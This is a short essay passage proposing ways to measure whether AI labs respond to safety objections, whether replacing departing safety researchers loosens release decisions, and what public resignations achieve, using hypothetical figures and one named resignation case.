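Labs could test whether people who are hard to replace have more influence by recording safety objections and the outcome of each. Suppose reviewers who do not know the outcomes choose 100 equally serious objections, half of them from people who would be hard to replace. If managers changed the plan after 30 of those 50 objections but only 10 of the others, they were responding to who objected as well as to the argument. If they changed it after about 20 in each group, the threat that someone might leave would seem to matter little.

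A lab could also test the fear that less careful people will replace departing safety researchers. It could give the departing researchers and their successors the same 20 past release decisions, with the results removed, and ask which releases they would have delayed. If the departing researchers would have delayed 12 and their successors five, staying matters a great deal. If both groups would have delayed about the same number, researchers with this fear would have less reason to stay.

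The effect of public resignations is harder to measure because they tend to happen when a lab is already in trouble. Coxon's is an especially poor test because he accused two companies at once, just after a petition and a series of incidents that had affected the whole industry. A better test would look at many resignations over safety, some public and some quiet, and compare what each lab did in the following six months with what similar labs did under the same political pressure. It should count delayed releases, computing power for safety work and access for outside evaluators, but not essays or interviews.

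Most of this information is confidential. Evaluators working inside a lab could collect it and publish only the totals, if their agreement with the lab allowed it.
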